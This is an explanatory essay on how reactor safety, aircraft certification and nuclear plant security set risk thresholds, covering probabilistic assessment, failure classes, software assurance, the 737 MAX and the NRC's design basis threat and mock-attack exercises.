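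A valve stuck open acts as a small leak, and a plant that can survive a large leak may not survive a small one. After a large break, the pressure collapses, so low-pressure pumps can flood the core. After a small leak, the pressure stays too high for those pumps to force water in, and the core depends on smaller, high-pressure pumps and on operators who leave them running. The single-failure assumption didn't cover this accident either, because the backup pumps, the valve and the operators' understanding of the plant all failed on the same morning.

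Probabilistic analysis had come closer to predicting the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and human error as major dangers four years earlier. General Electric had given a more general warning in the 1960s, when it argued that the AEC's design-basis events overlooked small mishaps that could grow into serious accidents. But Rasmussen's team had modelled a pressurised-water reactor of a different make, and none of its accident sequences included operators misreading a meter and turning off pumps they needed. Most of the radioactive material stayed inside the containment, which fits the team's prediction that most core melts would do little harm to the public.

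American plants of this general type had logged some 200 reactor-years by 1975, when about 50 were running, so the total by March 1979 was roughly 400. At the study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt by then was about 2%, and at the pessimistic end of its range it was about 10%. One accident can't settle which figure was right, but it favours the higher frequencies, and it added weight to the Lewis panel's doubts about the error range.

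### Putting numbers on "credible"

The AEC's definition of the maximum credible accident did not include a frequency. *A New Treatment of Low Probability Events with Particular Application to Nuclear Power Plant Incidents* (Critchley, 1984) records many meanings of "credible" among nuclear engineers. Its glossary describes an "incredible" failure as one involving a mechanism whose existence is beyond reasonable belief, which is a judgement about how the world works and does not imply a frequency.

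The dispute over failed shutdowns led the AEC's staff to write down numbers for the first time, though only informally. They wanted the chance of a major accident below one in a million per year, and allowed any single scenario, such as a failed shutdown or tornado damage, a tenth of that. The table compares their figures with others from the period. Wellock reports the first three, and the last two come from Griesmeyer and Okrent.

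| Source of the number | What it applies to | Yearly frequency |
|---|---|---|
| AEC staff, informal goal | All major accidents at one reactor | 1 in 1 million |
| AEC staff, informal goal | Any single accident scenario | 1 in 10 million |
| AEC, early 1970s | "Class 9" accidents, the most severe, which it judged not credible | 1 in 100 million |
| Bowen, Britain, 1975 proposal | Death of an individual because of one industrial facility | 1 in 100,000 |
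| Canadian working group, 1978 proposal | A lethal radiation dose to any nearby resident | 1 in 1 million |

These figures can't be ranked simply by strictness because they count different things. A major accident may kill nobody, or may spare a particular neighbour who is upwind. The AEC used the "Class 9" figure for a different purpose from the others, to justify leaving the worst accidents out of its environmental impact statements. When the Environmental Protection Agency pressed the AEC to support the figure with more than judgement, it pointed to Rasmussen's study, which was not yet finished.

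Nobody could check the smallest probabilities against experience. Showing with 95% confidence that an event happens less than once in 10 million reactor-years requires about 30 million reactor-years without the event. A fleet of 100 reactors would need about 300,000 years to accumulate that much operation.

The Canadian proposal barred applicants from claiming that a special safety system, such as the automatic shutdown system, would fail less than once in 1,000 demands, whatever their calculations showed. This would have ruled out General Electric's figure of one in 400 trillion. Applicants also had to add up the frequencies of all accidents within each range of radiation dose, which prevented the kind of splitting that Farmer's line allowed. But the working group did not explain how to ensure that the list of accidents was complete, or how to treat human errors that disabled several systems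 at once.

### Why fixed accidents survived

General Electric had wanted probabilities to replace much of the older approach. In the late 1960s it proposed making emergency cooling so reliable that containment designers could assume it would prevent major core damage. Clifford Beck replied that the company did not appreciate "independent lines of defense which differ in nature and in objective". A strong containment building can still help if somebody has miscalculated the reliability of the cooling pumps, but if the building's strength depends on the same calculation, one mistake can make both fail.

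Fixed accidents also gave engineers something to design against. A designer can calculate how much water a pump must deliver or how much pressure a wall must hold after a specified pipe break, but not from a core-melt frequency alone. Regulators could also check the result, because they and the company can both calculate whether the fuel cladding stays below its temperature limit after a given break. By contrast, General Electric's and the AEC staff's estimates of the chance of a failed shutdown had differed by a factor of about 400 billion.

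According to the NRC's *No Undue Risk*, a history of reactor safety improvements, generous safety margins originally compensated for scarce data, limited operating experience and weak computers. All three improved, but some engineers doubted that more data would ever be enough. Critchley argued that frequencies for catastrophes were illusory because each catastrophe is unique and belongs to no stable series. Fault trees need records only of component failures, so his argument goes too far as an objection to them. It has more force against the total frequency they produce, which omits any combination of failures that nobody foresaw.

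Probabilities proved most useful for finding what the fixed list had left out. Rasmussen's team had identified the loss of all alternating-current power, known as a station blackout, as an important route to core damage, and in 1988 the NRC adopted a rule requiring plants to cope with one. In 1990 the agency published NUREG-1150, a new assessment of five plants based on more than 15 years of additional research and operating data. This time, in June 1989, it had set up a formal committee of outside experts to review the work. The results resembled Rasmussen's but suggested that plants were safer than his team had estimated. The NRC kept its design-basis accidents, and in a 1995 policy statement it told staff to use probabilities to complement them. Bartel points out that the agency also could not replace its fixed requirements quickly, because so many existing regulations depended on them.

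## Failure classes and probability targets in aircraft certification, 1960s to 2024

While reactor regulators argued over whether probabilities should replace fixed accidents, aircraft certifiers settled on using both. Designers of early airliners had followed the principle that no single fault should cause a crash. In the 1960s, as aircraft acquired more systems whose failure could bring them down, British officials began to set limits on how often failures could occur, starting with the supersonic airliner Concorde. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) adopted the approach in a circular, *System Design Analysis* (1982). Its current requirements are in a rule, *System Safety Assessments* (2024). An accompanying circular, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), describes one acceptable way to comply.

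### Four classes of failure

The manufacturer first lists the aircraft's functions, such as steering or keeping the cabin pressurised, and works out what would happen if each one stopped or malfunctioned. Each result is a failure condition, meaning the effect of one or more failures on the aircraft and the people aboard. Some, such as the loss of the entertainment screens, do not affect safety. The FAA sorts the rest into four classes.

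| Class | Typical effect | Highest permitted frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins, slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 flight hours |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins or more work, passengers in distress and possibly injured | 1 in 100,000 flight hours |
| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few people other than the crew seriously hurt or killed | 1 in 10 million flight hours |
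| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion flight hours |

The frequencies are averages over the whole life of every aircraft of a type. Each step up in severity requires a failure to be 100 times rarer, so the table is a stepped version of Farmer's curve. Under the maximum credible accident standard, reactor engineers could leave out a burst pressure vessel because they judged it incredible. Aircraft designers instead start from the consequence of a failure, which determines how rare the failure has to be.

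Data on component failures are rarely precise, so the FAA will generally accept a calculated frequency up to three times the limit for the two worst failure classes.

For a catastrophic failure condition, the designer must show both that its frequency is low enough and that the aircraft would survive the failure of any single part on any flight, however reliable the part is. If the loss of one bolt would destroy the aircraft, the design is normally rejected, even if such bolts break only once in ten billion hours. Several failures count as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. General Electric's estimate for failed reactor shutdowns would have been hard to justify under that requirement.

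The old idea of an incredible accident survives in one narrow exception. A manufacturer may disregard a single failure if any knowledgeable, experienced person would conclude that it would not occur. The FAA does not allow manufacturers to use probabilities to make that judgement.

The 2024 rule tightened the treatment of hidden faults. Until then, American regulations did not prevent the FAA from certifying an aircraft with an undetected fault that could combine with one more failure to destroy it. Suppose a main valve has a backup, the aircraft is lost if both fail, and nobody notices a broken backup until a mechanic inspects it. If the main valve fails once in a million hours, the chance that the backup is already broken can be about 1 in 1,000:

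1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

A backup that fails once in 100,000 hours would then need an inspection every 100 hours. If the main valve failed ten times as often, mechanics would have to inspect the backup every 10 hours. Under the new rule, the manufacturer must first show that it has no practical way to design out this combination, such as adding a monitor that detects the broken backup.

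Some dangers don't fit this scheme. Evacuations happen in such varied circumstances that the FAA could not define scenarios for analysing escape slides and emergency lighting, so it requires specific design features or reliability tests instead. It also excludes sabotage from the external events that manufacturers must consider.

### Where one in a billion comes from

The catastrophic limit comes from a calculation by the British authorities, which the FAA describes in its circular. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and estimated that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Systems could therefore cause one severe accident per 10 million hours.

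The manufacturer was supposed to add up the probabilities of all the catastrophic failure conditions and show that the total stayed below that figure. This proved onerous and rather impractical. The authorities therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred such conditions and gave each an equal share:

1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1 in 1 billion per flight hour

All three inputs are round numbers, and the assumed count of 100 failure conditions is the weakest. The limit applies to each condition separately, so an aircraft with 300 conditions at the limit would be allowed three times as many accidents as the British intended. Okrent had found the same flaw in Farmer's curve.

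In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) applied the limit to a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years. A failure at the limit would have about a 10% chance of occurring even once in that time. If a hundred different failures were each this likely, they would together cause about ten accidents.

The FAA says its probability figures are not targets for the accident rate. It has kept them because aircraft designed using them, along with the single-failure rule and engineering judgement, have proved acceptably safe in service. It also won't accept a calculated probability of one in a billion for a failure that experience shows can happen.

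Experience sometimes contradicts the calculated probabilities. Boeing had estimated that batteries on its 787 would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013 it happened on two aircraft, before the fleet had flown 100,000 hours. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) asked the FAA to ensure that manufacturers identified and justified the assumptions in such analyses, and the 2024 circular contains guidance on this. Strigini's 2025 talk, *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, starts from the observation that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong.

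### Why software gets a level instead of a probability

Engineers can count how often a relay fails because relays wear out, but software doesn't wear out. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), NASA researchers Butler and Finelli pointed out that any faults in a program are there from the start, and that the program fails when an input happens to reach one. Running a second copy doesn't protect against such a fault, because both copies fail on the same input.

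Manufacturers can ask separate teams to write different versions of the same software, but in experiments such versions have failed together more often than they would if their failures were independent. Littlewood and Strigini explain that an input one team finds difficult is likely to be difficult for another team too. An analyst therefore can't multiply the versions' failure rates to get the probability that they all fail together, even if somebody could measure those rates.

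The FAA instead accepts evidence about how the developers worked. The manufacturer assigns a development assurance level based on the worst failure condition the software could contribute to, from level A for catastrophic conditions to level D for minor ones. The level determines how much the developers must specify, check and document. DO-178C, the industry standard that the FAA recognises, has 26 objectives for level D and 71 for level A. At level C the tests must run every statement in the program. At level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program extends a flap only when the speed is low and a lever is down, the testers must show that changing either condition alone changes whether the flap extends. These checks depend on people being able to trace written requirements into the code, which is one reason neural networks fit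 the standard badly.

Nobody has established what failure rate a given level delivers. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data, because its writers had no confidence in the methods then available. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini recalled that they had once paraphrased DO-178B, the previous version, as requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody could prove it, and then accepting other, insufficient evidence. Some people called this a caricature. Others used the same argument to defend the standard, saying that if nobody can demonstrate the probability, a regulator is right not to ask for it. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed, because the uncertainty remains even if nobody puts a number on it. They also complained that after twenty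 years the industry still had little hard evidence on how well the recommended practices worked.

A good track record gives less assurance about the next system than one might expect. Suppose a development method has produced ten systems and all ten met their reliability requirements. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, an observer who started with no opinion about the method should put the chance that the eleventh falls short at 1 in 12. Few methods have even this much documented success.

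### How much testing would be enough

The obvious alternative is to run the software for a long time and see whether it fails. Suppose it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of seeing no failures in n hours is e^(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a perfect test, set that chance to 5%:

e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n

After n hours without a failure, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 3/n per hour. A thousand hours without a failure show only that the software fails less than about once in 330 hours. To show a rate no higher than one failure in a billion hours, the tester needs three billion hours, or about 340,000 years. Running 1,000 copies at once reduces this to 340 years, and a single failure means even more testing is needed.

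Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. Someone who has watched a program run for n hours without failing, and knows nothing else about it, should give it even odds of lasting another n hours. To give it even odds of lasting a billion hours, that person would first have to watch it run without failing for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

Butler and Finelli used a stricter requirement, one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. A program that just met it would run for more than a million years, on average, before its first failure. They also considered whether testers could save time by fixing faults as they found them and extrapolating the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, they calculated that finding the last fault that had to be removed would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program. Testing finds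 the easily triggered faults first, and the remaining ones take longer and longer to find.

Since then, faster computers have made much longer simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that doubts about the test itself matter more when tests are longer. The simulated inputs may not resemble real flights, or the program that checks the results may be wrong, and running the same test for longer will not reveal either mistake.

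Testing is more useful when the tester already has good reason to trust the software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, describe a method for someone who has examined a system's design and development and is 95% confident that it contains no faults. After n hours without a failure, that person can expect about 10n more. A new type of aircraft might fly 100,000 hours in its first year, so 10,000 hours of failure-free testing would be enough to cover that year. The first year's flying then supports confidence in the second, and so on as the fleet grows. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the earliest passengers run a somewhat greater risk, but consider it tolerable.

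This makes the testing feasible, but the conclusion now depends heavily on the initial 95%. Littlewood and Strigini had warned that a strong prior belief needs its own evidence, and there is little evidence that development standards work.

### Why airliners are reliable anyway

Modern airliners nevertheless crash very rarely, and their systems cause only some of those crashes. The sociologist John Downer tries to explain this in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He argues that the tests and calculations can't be the main reason, because somebody always has to judge whether a test resembles the real world. When engineers fire dead birds into a running engine, for example, they must choose the number, size and speed of the birds, and a real flock may be different.

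Downer's explanation is that manufacturers change their designs slowly. Most of a new airliner closely resembles earlier ones that have flown for tens of millions of hours. Many similar aircraft fly every day, so weaknesses show up, and when one crashes, investigators find out why and regulators order changes across the fleet. On this account, engineers learned to build reliable airliners over several decades and through a great many accidents. They have no such experience to draw on for a new kind of machine, or one built in small numbers. Downer contrasts airliners with nuclear reactors, which have far fewer operating hours to learn from and whose accidents are too damaging to serve as lessons.

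Concorde illustrates his point. The fleet flew about 240,000 hours in total. Even without the crash near Paris in 2000, that record would have shown only that the crash rate was below about 1 in 80,000 hours.

Common airliners accumulate far more flying hours. Bloomfield and Rushby estimate that all the aircraft of a modern type together make between 100 million and a billion flights, averaging about 90 minutes each. The lower figure gives 150 million hours. If the systems caused no accidents in that time, the 3/n rule would put their accident rate below 1 in 50 million hours, well within the 1 in 10 million that the British allowed for all systems together. That record would still be twenty times too weak to confirm a calculated rate of 1 in a billion for any single failure condition.

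Defenders of formal assurance can cite *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong*, in which Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident of a modern aircraft has resulted from a failure of verification, the step that checks whether a system and its software meet their safety requirements. They trace the failures to faulty requirements, written when engineers misunderstood a hazard or what the system needed to do about it. If that is right, the laborious checking of code against requirements probably deserves some of the credit, because engineers can't have learned to avoid coding errors from crashes that coding errors didn't cause.

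Downer could reply that flight software has also changed slowly, and that engineers learn from minor incidents as well as crashes. The two explanations are compatible, and they are hard to separate because manufacturers have followed strict standards while making gradual changes. In *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, Bishop agrees that testing before release cannot establish the reliability that avionics needs. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults in service makes a fleet considerably safer over time, even if some repairs are imperfect. The model supports Downer's emphasis on learning, but it requires software good enough for the early faults to be survivable.

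### The Boeing 737 MAX

Airlines had flown earlier 737s for half a century, so the 737 MAX had the sort of ancestry that Downer considers important. But Boeing gave it larger engines, mounted further forward, which made the controls feel too light when the nose was unusually high. To correct this, Boeing added a software function called MCAS (the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. MCAS used only one sensor at a time to measure the wing's angle to the airflow, although the aircraft had two.

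Boeing rated an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. The single-failure rule applies only to catastrophic conditions, so the rating permitted a design in which one faulty sensor could set off MCAS. A "major" condition also usually needs much less analysis than a hazardous or catastrophic one. Boeing kept the rating after it extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, compared with 0.6 degrees in the original design.

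The rating depended on how the pilots responded. Boeing assumed that they would notice the nose dropping and respond within about four seconds by pulling back on the control column and correcting the stabiliser with switches. If the movement continued, they could cut power to the stabiliser's motor, following a procedure they already knew for a runaway stabiliser. The failure would then mean extra work for the crew, but if the pilots didn't respond this way, the aircraft could dive into the ground.

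Certification practice allowed this kind of assumption. The FAA does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If pilots can recognise a failure and the response doesn't overload them, the analyst may treat the response as successful. This effectively sets the probability of a successful response at 1, in a calculation where failure probabilities for valves and relays go down to billionths.

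On 29 October 2018 a Lion Air MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people. A miscalibrated sensor had read about 21 degrees too high, so MCAS pushed the nose down. Each time the pilots corrected the stabiliser, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later because the sensor reading was still too high. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed after another false sensor reading, killing 157.

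Indonesian investigators found that Boeing had not properly considered repeated MCAS activations, and that because MCAS was rated "major", it had not received the more rigorous analysis that might have exposed the danger of relying on one sensor. The NTSB found that in simulator tests, Boeing's engineers had moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, but had not simulated the sensor failure that might cause this. In the accidents, the same false sensor reading also set off a violently shaking control column and warnings about airspeed and altitude, so the pilots had to work out what was wrong amid several alarms. A US House committee reported that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic.

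The pilots' part in the accidents is still disputed. The day before the Lion Air crash, another crew flew the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely after a third pilot in the cockpit helped them identify the problem. The NTSB and its French counterpart later objected that the Ethiopian investigation paid too little attention to the crew's performance. But a safety assessment has to hold for the crews that airlines actually employ, and two of the three crews that met this failure in service lost their aircraft.

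The redesigned MCAS compares both sensors and activates only once for each high reading. Instructions in a certification law that Congress passed in 2020 led the FAA to stress in its 2024 circular that manufacturers should document failure modes and pilots' response times. They should now check that crews will recognise a warning and can be expected to act in time, and consider what happens if crews respond late or not at all. In complicated cases they may need simulator or flight tests to confirm how crews will respond. The FAA still does not ask for a probability of crew error, so whether a failure counts as major or catastrophic can depend on a judgement about how quickly surprised pilots will understand it.

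## The design basis threat in nuclear security, 1970s to 2026

Nuclear operators, unlike aircraft manufacturers, must consider sabotage in their safety assessments, because attackers could cause a meltdown or steal material for a bomb. In the late 1970s the NRC therefore wrote a design basis threat (DBT), which describes the attackers that a plant's protection must defeat.

### Attackers choose where to strike

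The two emergency pumps in the earlier example rarely failed together unless a single cause disabled both. An attacker who knows the plant can be that cause by blowing up both pumps on the same night. A third pump in the same room would take the attacker only a few more minutes to destroy.

Security planners therefore look for target sets, which are minimal combinations of equipment and operators' actions whose loss would probably damage the core or uncover the spent fuel. If a reactor has two pumps and either can cool it alone, the two pumps form a target set, and the guards succeed if they save one of them. But attackers need to destroy only one of a plant's many target sets.

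Averages are misleading for the same reason. Suppose a plant has three ways in, and the guards would stop 99% of attacks on two of them but only 60% on the third. They would stop 86% of attackers who picked a route at random, but only 60% of those who had studied the plant and chose the weakest route. Strengthening the other two routes would not raise that 60%.

Nobody can extrapolate the frequency of attacks either, as the Dutch did with their tides, because attackers, unlike storms, respond to defences. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long pressed for stricter nuclear security, gives an example in *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026). Al Qaeda considered targeting a nuclear plant near New York in the September 11 attacks, but decided against it partly because its planners wrongly believed the airspace was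 protected.

### The attackers in the American rule

The public version of the DBT is 10 CFR 73.1, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose and scope* section for nuclear security. Power reactors must defend against sabotage that would release radioactivity. Plants that handle weapons-usable material must also defend against theft. The two descriptions are nearly identical, and they include:

- one or more groups, or separate individuals, who attack through one or several entry points by force, stealth or deception
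- people with military training who are willing to kill or be killed and who know which equipment to destroy
- an insider who passes on information, or who opens doors, disables alarms and joins the fighting
- automatic weapons with silencers, explosives, incapacitating agents, and vehicles for use on land or water
- a vehicle bomb, delivered by land or water, which the attackers may combine with an assault
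- a cyber attack.

The rule also lists an internal threat separately from the help an insider might give to outsiders. Some writers on AI security now treat the AI system itself as the insider.

The rule omits the number of attackers, their exact weapons and the size of the bomb. The NRC gave operators those details in orders issued in April 2003 but withholds them from the public. A security manager needs them as much as the Dutch builder needed the figure of 5.00 m, but publishing them would tell attackers how large a force they would need. Van Dantzig could tell the Delta Committee that its level was too low, and everyone could examine his reasons, but outsiders can't challenge a number they have never seen. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, noted in *Nuclear Power Plants* (2006) that this secrecy made it hard for the NRC to answer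 doubts about whether its DBT matched the real threat.

The NRC has usually expanded the list after an attack. It added the vehicle bomb after the World Trade Center bombing and a vehicle intrusion at a nuclear plant, both in 1993. In response to the September 11 attacks, it issued orders in April 2003 that increased the number of attackers, the range of weapons and the size of the bomb. Congress then told the NRC to revise the DBT through a public rulemaking and to consider 12 factors, including large explosives and attackers with sophisticated knowledge of the plant (Congressional Research Service, 2008). The resulting rule, the NRC's *Design Basis Threat* (2007), turned requirements like those in the 2003 orders into a general regulation.

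### Enemy states and aircraft

Under a companion rule, 10 CFR 50.13, operators need not defend against an "enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another person. The rule dates from 1967, when officials feared that Cuba might attack a reactor in Florida. An electricity company can't be expected to fight an army, so the rule leaves that job to the government.

The words "or other person" make the boundary less clear, because a terrorist group could also count as an enemy of the United States. The NRC did not use the rule to excuse operators from defending against al Qaeda. It argued instead that a private security force cannot reasonably be expected to defend against every threat, and gave air attacks as an example. World Nuclear News' *NRC updates terrorism regulations* summarised the revised DBT as covering attack by land, water and internet but not by air. Operators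 must still have readily available means of limiting the damage from an air attack.

The exclusion for enemy states depends on who the attackers are. Air attacks are excluded based on how much one can reasonably ask of a private company, which is harder to define and easier to dispute.

### How the NRC makes a design basis threat

GAO examined the process behind the 2003 revision and found it "generally logical and well defined". The process begins with a threat assessment. The NRC gathers no intelligence of its own, so its staff read other agencies' reports to learn which weapons and tactics terrorists have acquired and how they have used them.

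The staff then screen each weapon or tactic, using a method they began developing in 1999. They first discard anything already in the DBT and anything a foreign military would be more likely to use than a terrorist group. For each remaining item, they consider who has used it, where, how often and against what sort of target, and how easily someone could buy it. A weapon insurgents have used in a civil war counts for less than one terrorists have used in a stable country, because attackers in the United States would find it harder than those insurgents did to move equipment and keep their plans secret.

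The staff then recommend DBT changes to the NRC's commissioners, who decide, as a matter of policy, what operators must be able to handle. The staff normally report on the threat twice a year, so the commissioners can revise the DBT when the threat changes.

The staff relied heavily on judgement to set the number of attackers in the 2003 DBT. They looked at the sizes of known terrorist cells around the world and chose a number within the range of most of them. They rejected a larger number because the authorities would be more likely to discover a larger group before it attacked. The September 11 attackers had worked in several teams, but the staff concluded that several such teams would not necessarily all attack one nuclear plant. Intelligence and law enforcement officials told GAO they had no information that contradicted this, but pointed out how little anyone knew about terrorist threats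 to nuclear plants.

Past attacks guided most of the other choices. The staff based the size of the vehicle bomb on earlier bombings. The largest of these in the United States, in Oklahoma City in 1995, had the force of 4,800 pounds of TNT. The staff left out attackers who arrive by air because terrorists had seldom attacked a fixed site that way.

Precedent gives the staff a defensible limit on the attackers they consider, since otherwise they could keep imagining worse ones indefinitely. But it is weakest against attackers who try something new. Lyman describes hijacked jets used as missiles as a threat that nobody had foreseen before September 11. A screen based on what terrorists had already done would probably have excluded that threat.

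### What changed after industry objected

GAO mainly criticized how the DBT changed between the staff's first recommendations and the final version. The staff who assessed the threat also collected comments on their draft from the nuclear industry. The industry wanted certain weapons removed, either because defending against them would be too expensive or because they were the weapons of an enemy state. The staff then dropped some weapons from the draft. They also decided against a larger vehicle bomb after hearing from the industry and others. The commissioners then excluded two weapons that the staff had concluded attackers could plausibly use against an American plant.

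NRC officials denied that the objections had caused the staff's changes. They said the staff had analysed the intelligence further and considered whether the required defences were reasonable. GAO said the process made it appear that the staff had based the changes on what the industry considered feasible rather than on the threat, though it did not claim to have disproved the officials' account.

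The NRC's explanation only partly answers the criticism, because it relies on a judgment about what defence is reasonable, which isn't a fact about terrorists. The explanation is also close to what the industry had been arguing. In a voting record on the later rule, one NRC commissioner described the DBT as the set of features "against which private security forces should reasonably have to defend". By that definition, the DBT was never purely an estimate of what attackers could do.

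Cost is a legitimate consideration. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's lobbying group, put the cost of security improvements after September 11 at more than $1.2 billion for 65 sites, or about $18 million each. Van Dantzig also weighed costs, but he did so openly and separately from estimating how high the sea might rise. If officials weigh costs while estimating the threat, nobody can tell which plausible attacks they left out because of the expense, or whether anyone else is preparing for them.

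GAO accepted that the commissioners could consider what was reasonable for a private force, but wanted them to write down their criteria. NRC officials replied that detailed criteria would reduce the commissioners' discretion. GAO also wanted the people who assessed the threat to be separate from those who collected the industry's comments. The NRC made that change. GAO later recorded that the threat staff would give senior managers an initial assessment, and other branches would then handle outside comments.

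### Mock attacks

Nobody can calculate how well guards will fight with the methods an engineer uses to check that a pump will deliver enough water. The NRC therefore tests guards with force-on-force exercises, in which a mock adversary team attacks the plant. Since 2005, the law has required these exercises at least once every three years.

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* describes the procedure used in 2025. Inspectors first tour the site, study its defences and try out attacks on a model of the plant. With help from members of the US Special Operations Command, they write scenarios that probe for weaknesses. Later, mock attackers carrying laser equipment instead of live weapons try to reach and "destroy" a complete target set. One group of guards fights them while another keeps protecting the real plant.

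An exercise is "effective" if the guards' protective strategy succeeds, and "ineffective" if it fails. It is "marginal" if the guards save the target set as a whole but lose part of it first, and "indeterminate" if something distorted the test too much for inspectors to judge the result. In 2025 the NRC ran 33 exercises during 18 inspections, including one at a fuel facility. Thirty were effective, one was marginal and two were ineffective. Eight exercises were ineffective from 2018 to 2025, with between zero and two each year.

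Guards did much worse in the 1990s. Lyman reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating, and that the mock attackers had caused a simulated meltdown at 27 of them. Those plants failed even though operators had strengthened their security before the tests. The two programmes differed, so one can't measure the improvement exactly, but Lyman, a severe critic of the NRC, agrees that it was significant.

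The exercises also reveal problems that inspectors would miss in a paper review. NRC staff wrote in a 2026 background document that they continued to find such weaknesses despite many earlier inspections. For example, they had advised guards on how to move and identify targets to avoid shooting one another.

A successful exercise is still weak evidence about any single plant. Guards who would lose half of all such attacks have a one in four chance of winning two in a row. The operator also knows when the exercise will take place, whereas a real attack would come without notice. GAO watched one inspection in which information about the planned attack may have leaked to the guards and helped them. The mock attackers are also limited to the numbers, weapons and tactics in the DBT, so winning is little evidence that the guards could stop a larger force. By 2006 the NRC had approved optional exercises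 against stronger attackers, but only for operators that had clearly won their first two exercises.

The attackers are not wholly independent either. NEI manages one of the two teams that attack power reactors, and two electricity companies manage the other. NRC inspectors and military advisers supervise both.

### Who should run the exercises

For decades, the industry has asked for more control over these tests. The NRC ended the earlier programme in 1998 and reinstated it after dissenting staff went to the press. The industry then proposed that plants test themselves while the NRC observed. David Orrik, the former Navy SEAL who led the NRC's testing team, called this "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping of whatever the industry decided it could afford". Lyman says the NRC was about to accept the plan when the September 11 attacks made that politically impossible.

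The NRC adopted a similar plan in April 2026. Its staff had proposed keeping two NRC-run exercises per inspection, arguing in *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) that a single exercise may end quickly or test only one narrow line of attack. In *Staff Requirements* (2026), the commissioners instead chose one NRC-run exercise and one that the operator runs while the NRC observes. After the current three-year cycle ends in 2028, the NRC will run no exercises and will observe only one run by the operator.

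The commissioners also approved two of the staff's proposals that take effect sooner. Operators may write the attack scenarios themselves, subject to the NRC's approval. Inspectors will no longer label exercises effective or ineffective, and losing one will not by itself count as a violation. The staff said the labels had encouraged a "win or lose" mindset and disputes over scenarios, and that artificial features of an exercise could distort the result. The NRC had already given every ineffective exercise since 2018 its lowest significance grade.

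The staff also plan to limit how many features of the DBT a scenario may combine, using a scoring method that the industry is developing. They expect this to make scenarios more realistic, but admit that people may think the exercises no longer test the full DBT. That worry seems justified, because if the rule covers attackers who combine a vehicle bomb, an insider and several assault teams, exercises that leave out one of these can't show that the guards would defeat all of them together.

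The law requires the NRC to conduct the evaluations and to limit conflicts of interest, and Lyman calls the plan to observe operators' own exercises "legally dubious". The commissioners told the staff to adjust oversight promptly if security performance declines, but a decline may be harder to detect without formal outcomes and with each operator running its own tests.

### The June 2026 proposal

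In June 2026, the NRC proposed a much wider revision of its security rules (NRC, 2026). President Trump had ordered the agency in May 2025 to reduce unnecessary burdens and make its security requirements "responsive to credible risks". The proposal keeps the attackers described in 10 CFR 73.1 but changes what the guards have to prevent and how much the NRC prescribes how they do it.

| Requirement for power reactors | Current rule | Proposed rule |
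|---|---|---|
| What security must prevent | Significant core damage and sabotage of spent fuel | A radioactive release above set dose limits |
| Confidence required | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
| Armed responders | At least ten | A number the operator works out and documents |
| Tactical drills | Four per year | Two per year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |

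The change in the first row matters most because it would replace the acceptance criterion. The proposed limits are those the NRC uses to license reactors, and they derive from the 25 rem limit in the 1962 siting rule. Under the current objective, guards fail if attackers cause a meltdown, even if the containment building holds. The same attack would be within the proposed limits if little enough radioactivity escaped.

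Operators who adopt this objective would look for "achievable" target sets. A target set is achievable if the attackers in the DBT could destroy it, its loss would irreversibly lead to a release above the limits, and nobody could limit the effects in time once the attackers were out of the way. For example, a small reactor's fuel might stay cool without pumps or people. If attackers could not cause such a release no matter what equipment they destroyed, the operator would be exempt from most of the physical security rule for power reactors. If the reactor stayed within the limits only because somebody opened a valve, the operator would have to ensure that this person could still open it during an attack. A plant with achievable target sets would need a full security programme.

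Operators could also rely on the police or other outside forces for some or all of the armed response. They would need the commissioners' approval to rely on outside forces entirely, and the plant's barriers would have to delay the attackers until help arrived.

The NRC estimates that the whole package would save $561 million over 30 years if future savings are discounted at 7% a year, or $1.01 billion at 3%. About 99% of the savings would go to the industry. The estimate also includes the effects of changes to drug testing, fatigue reporting and the handling of classified information, so it does not measure how much operators would save on guards.

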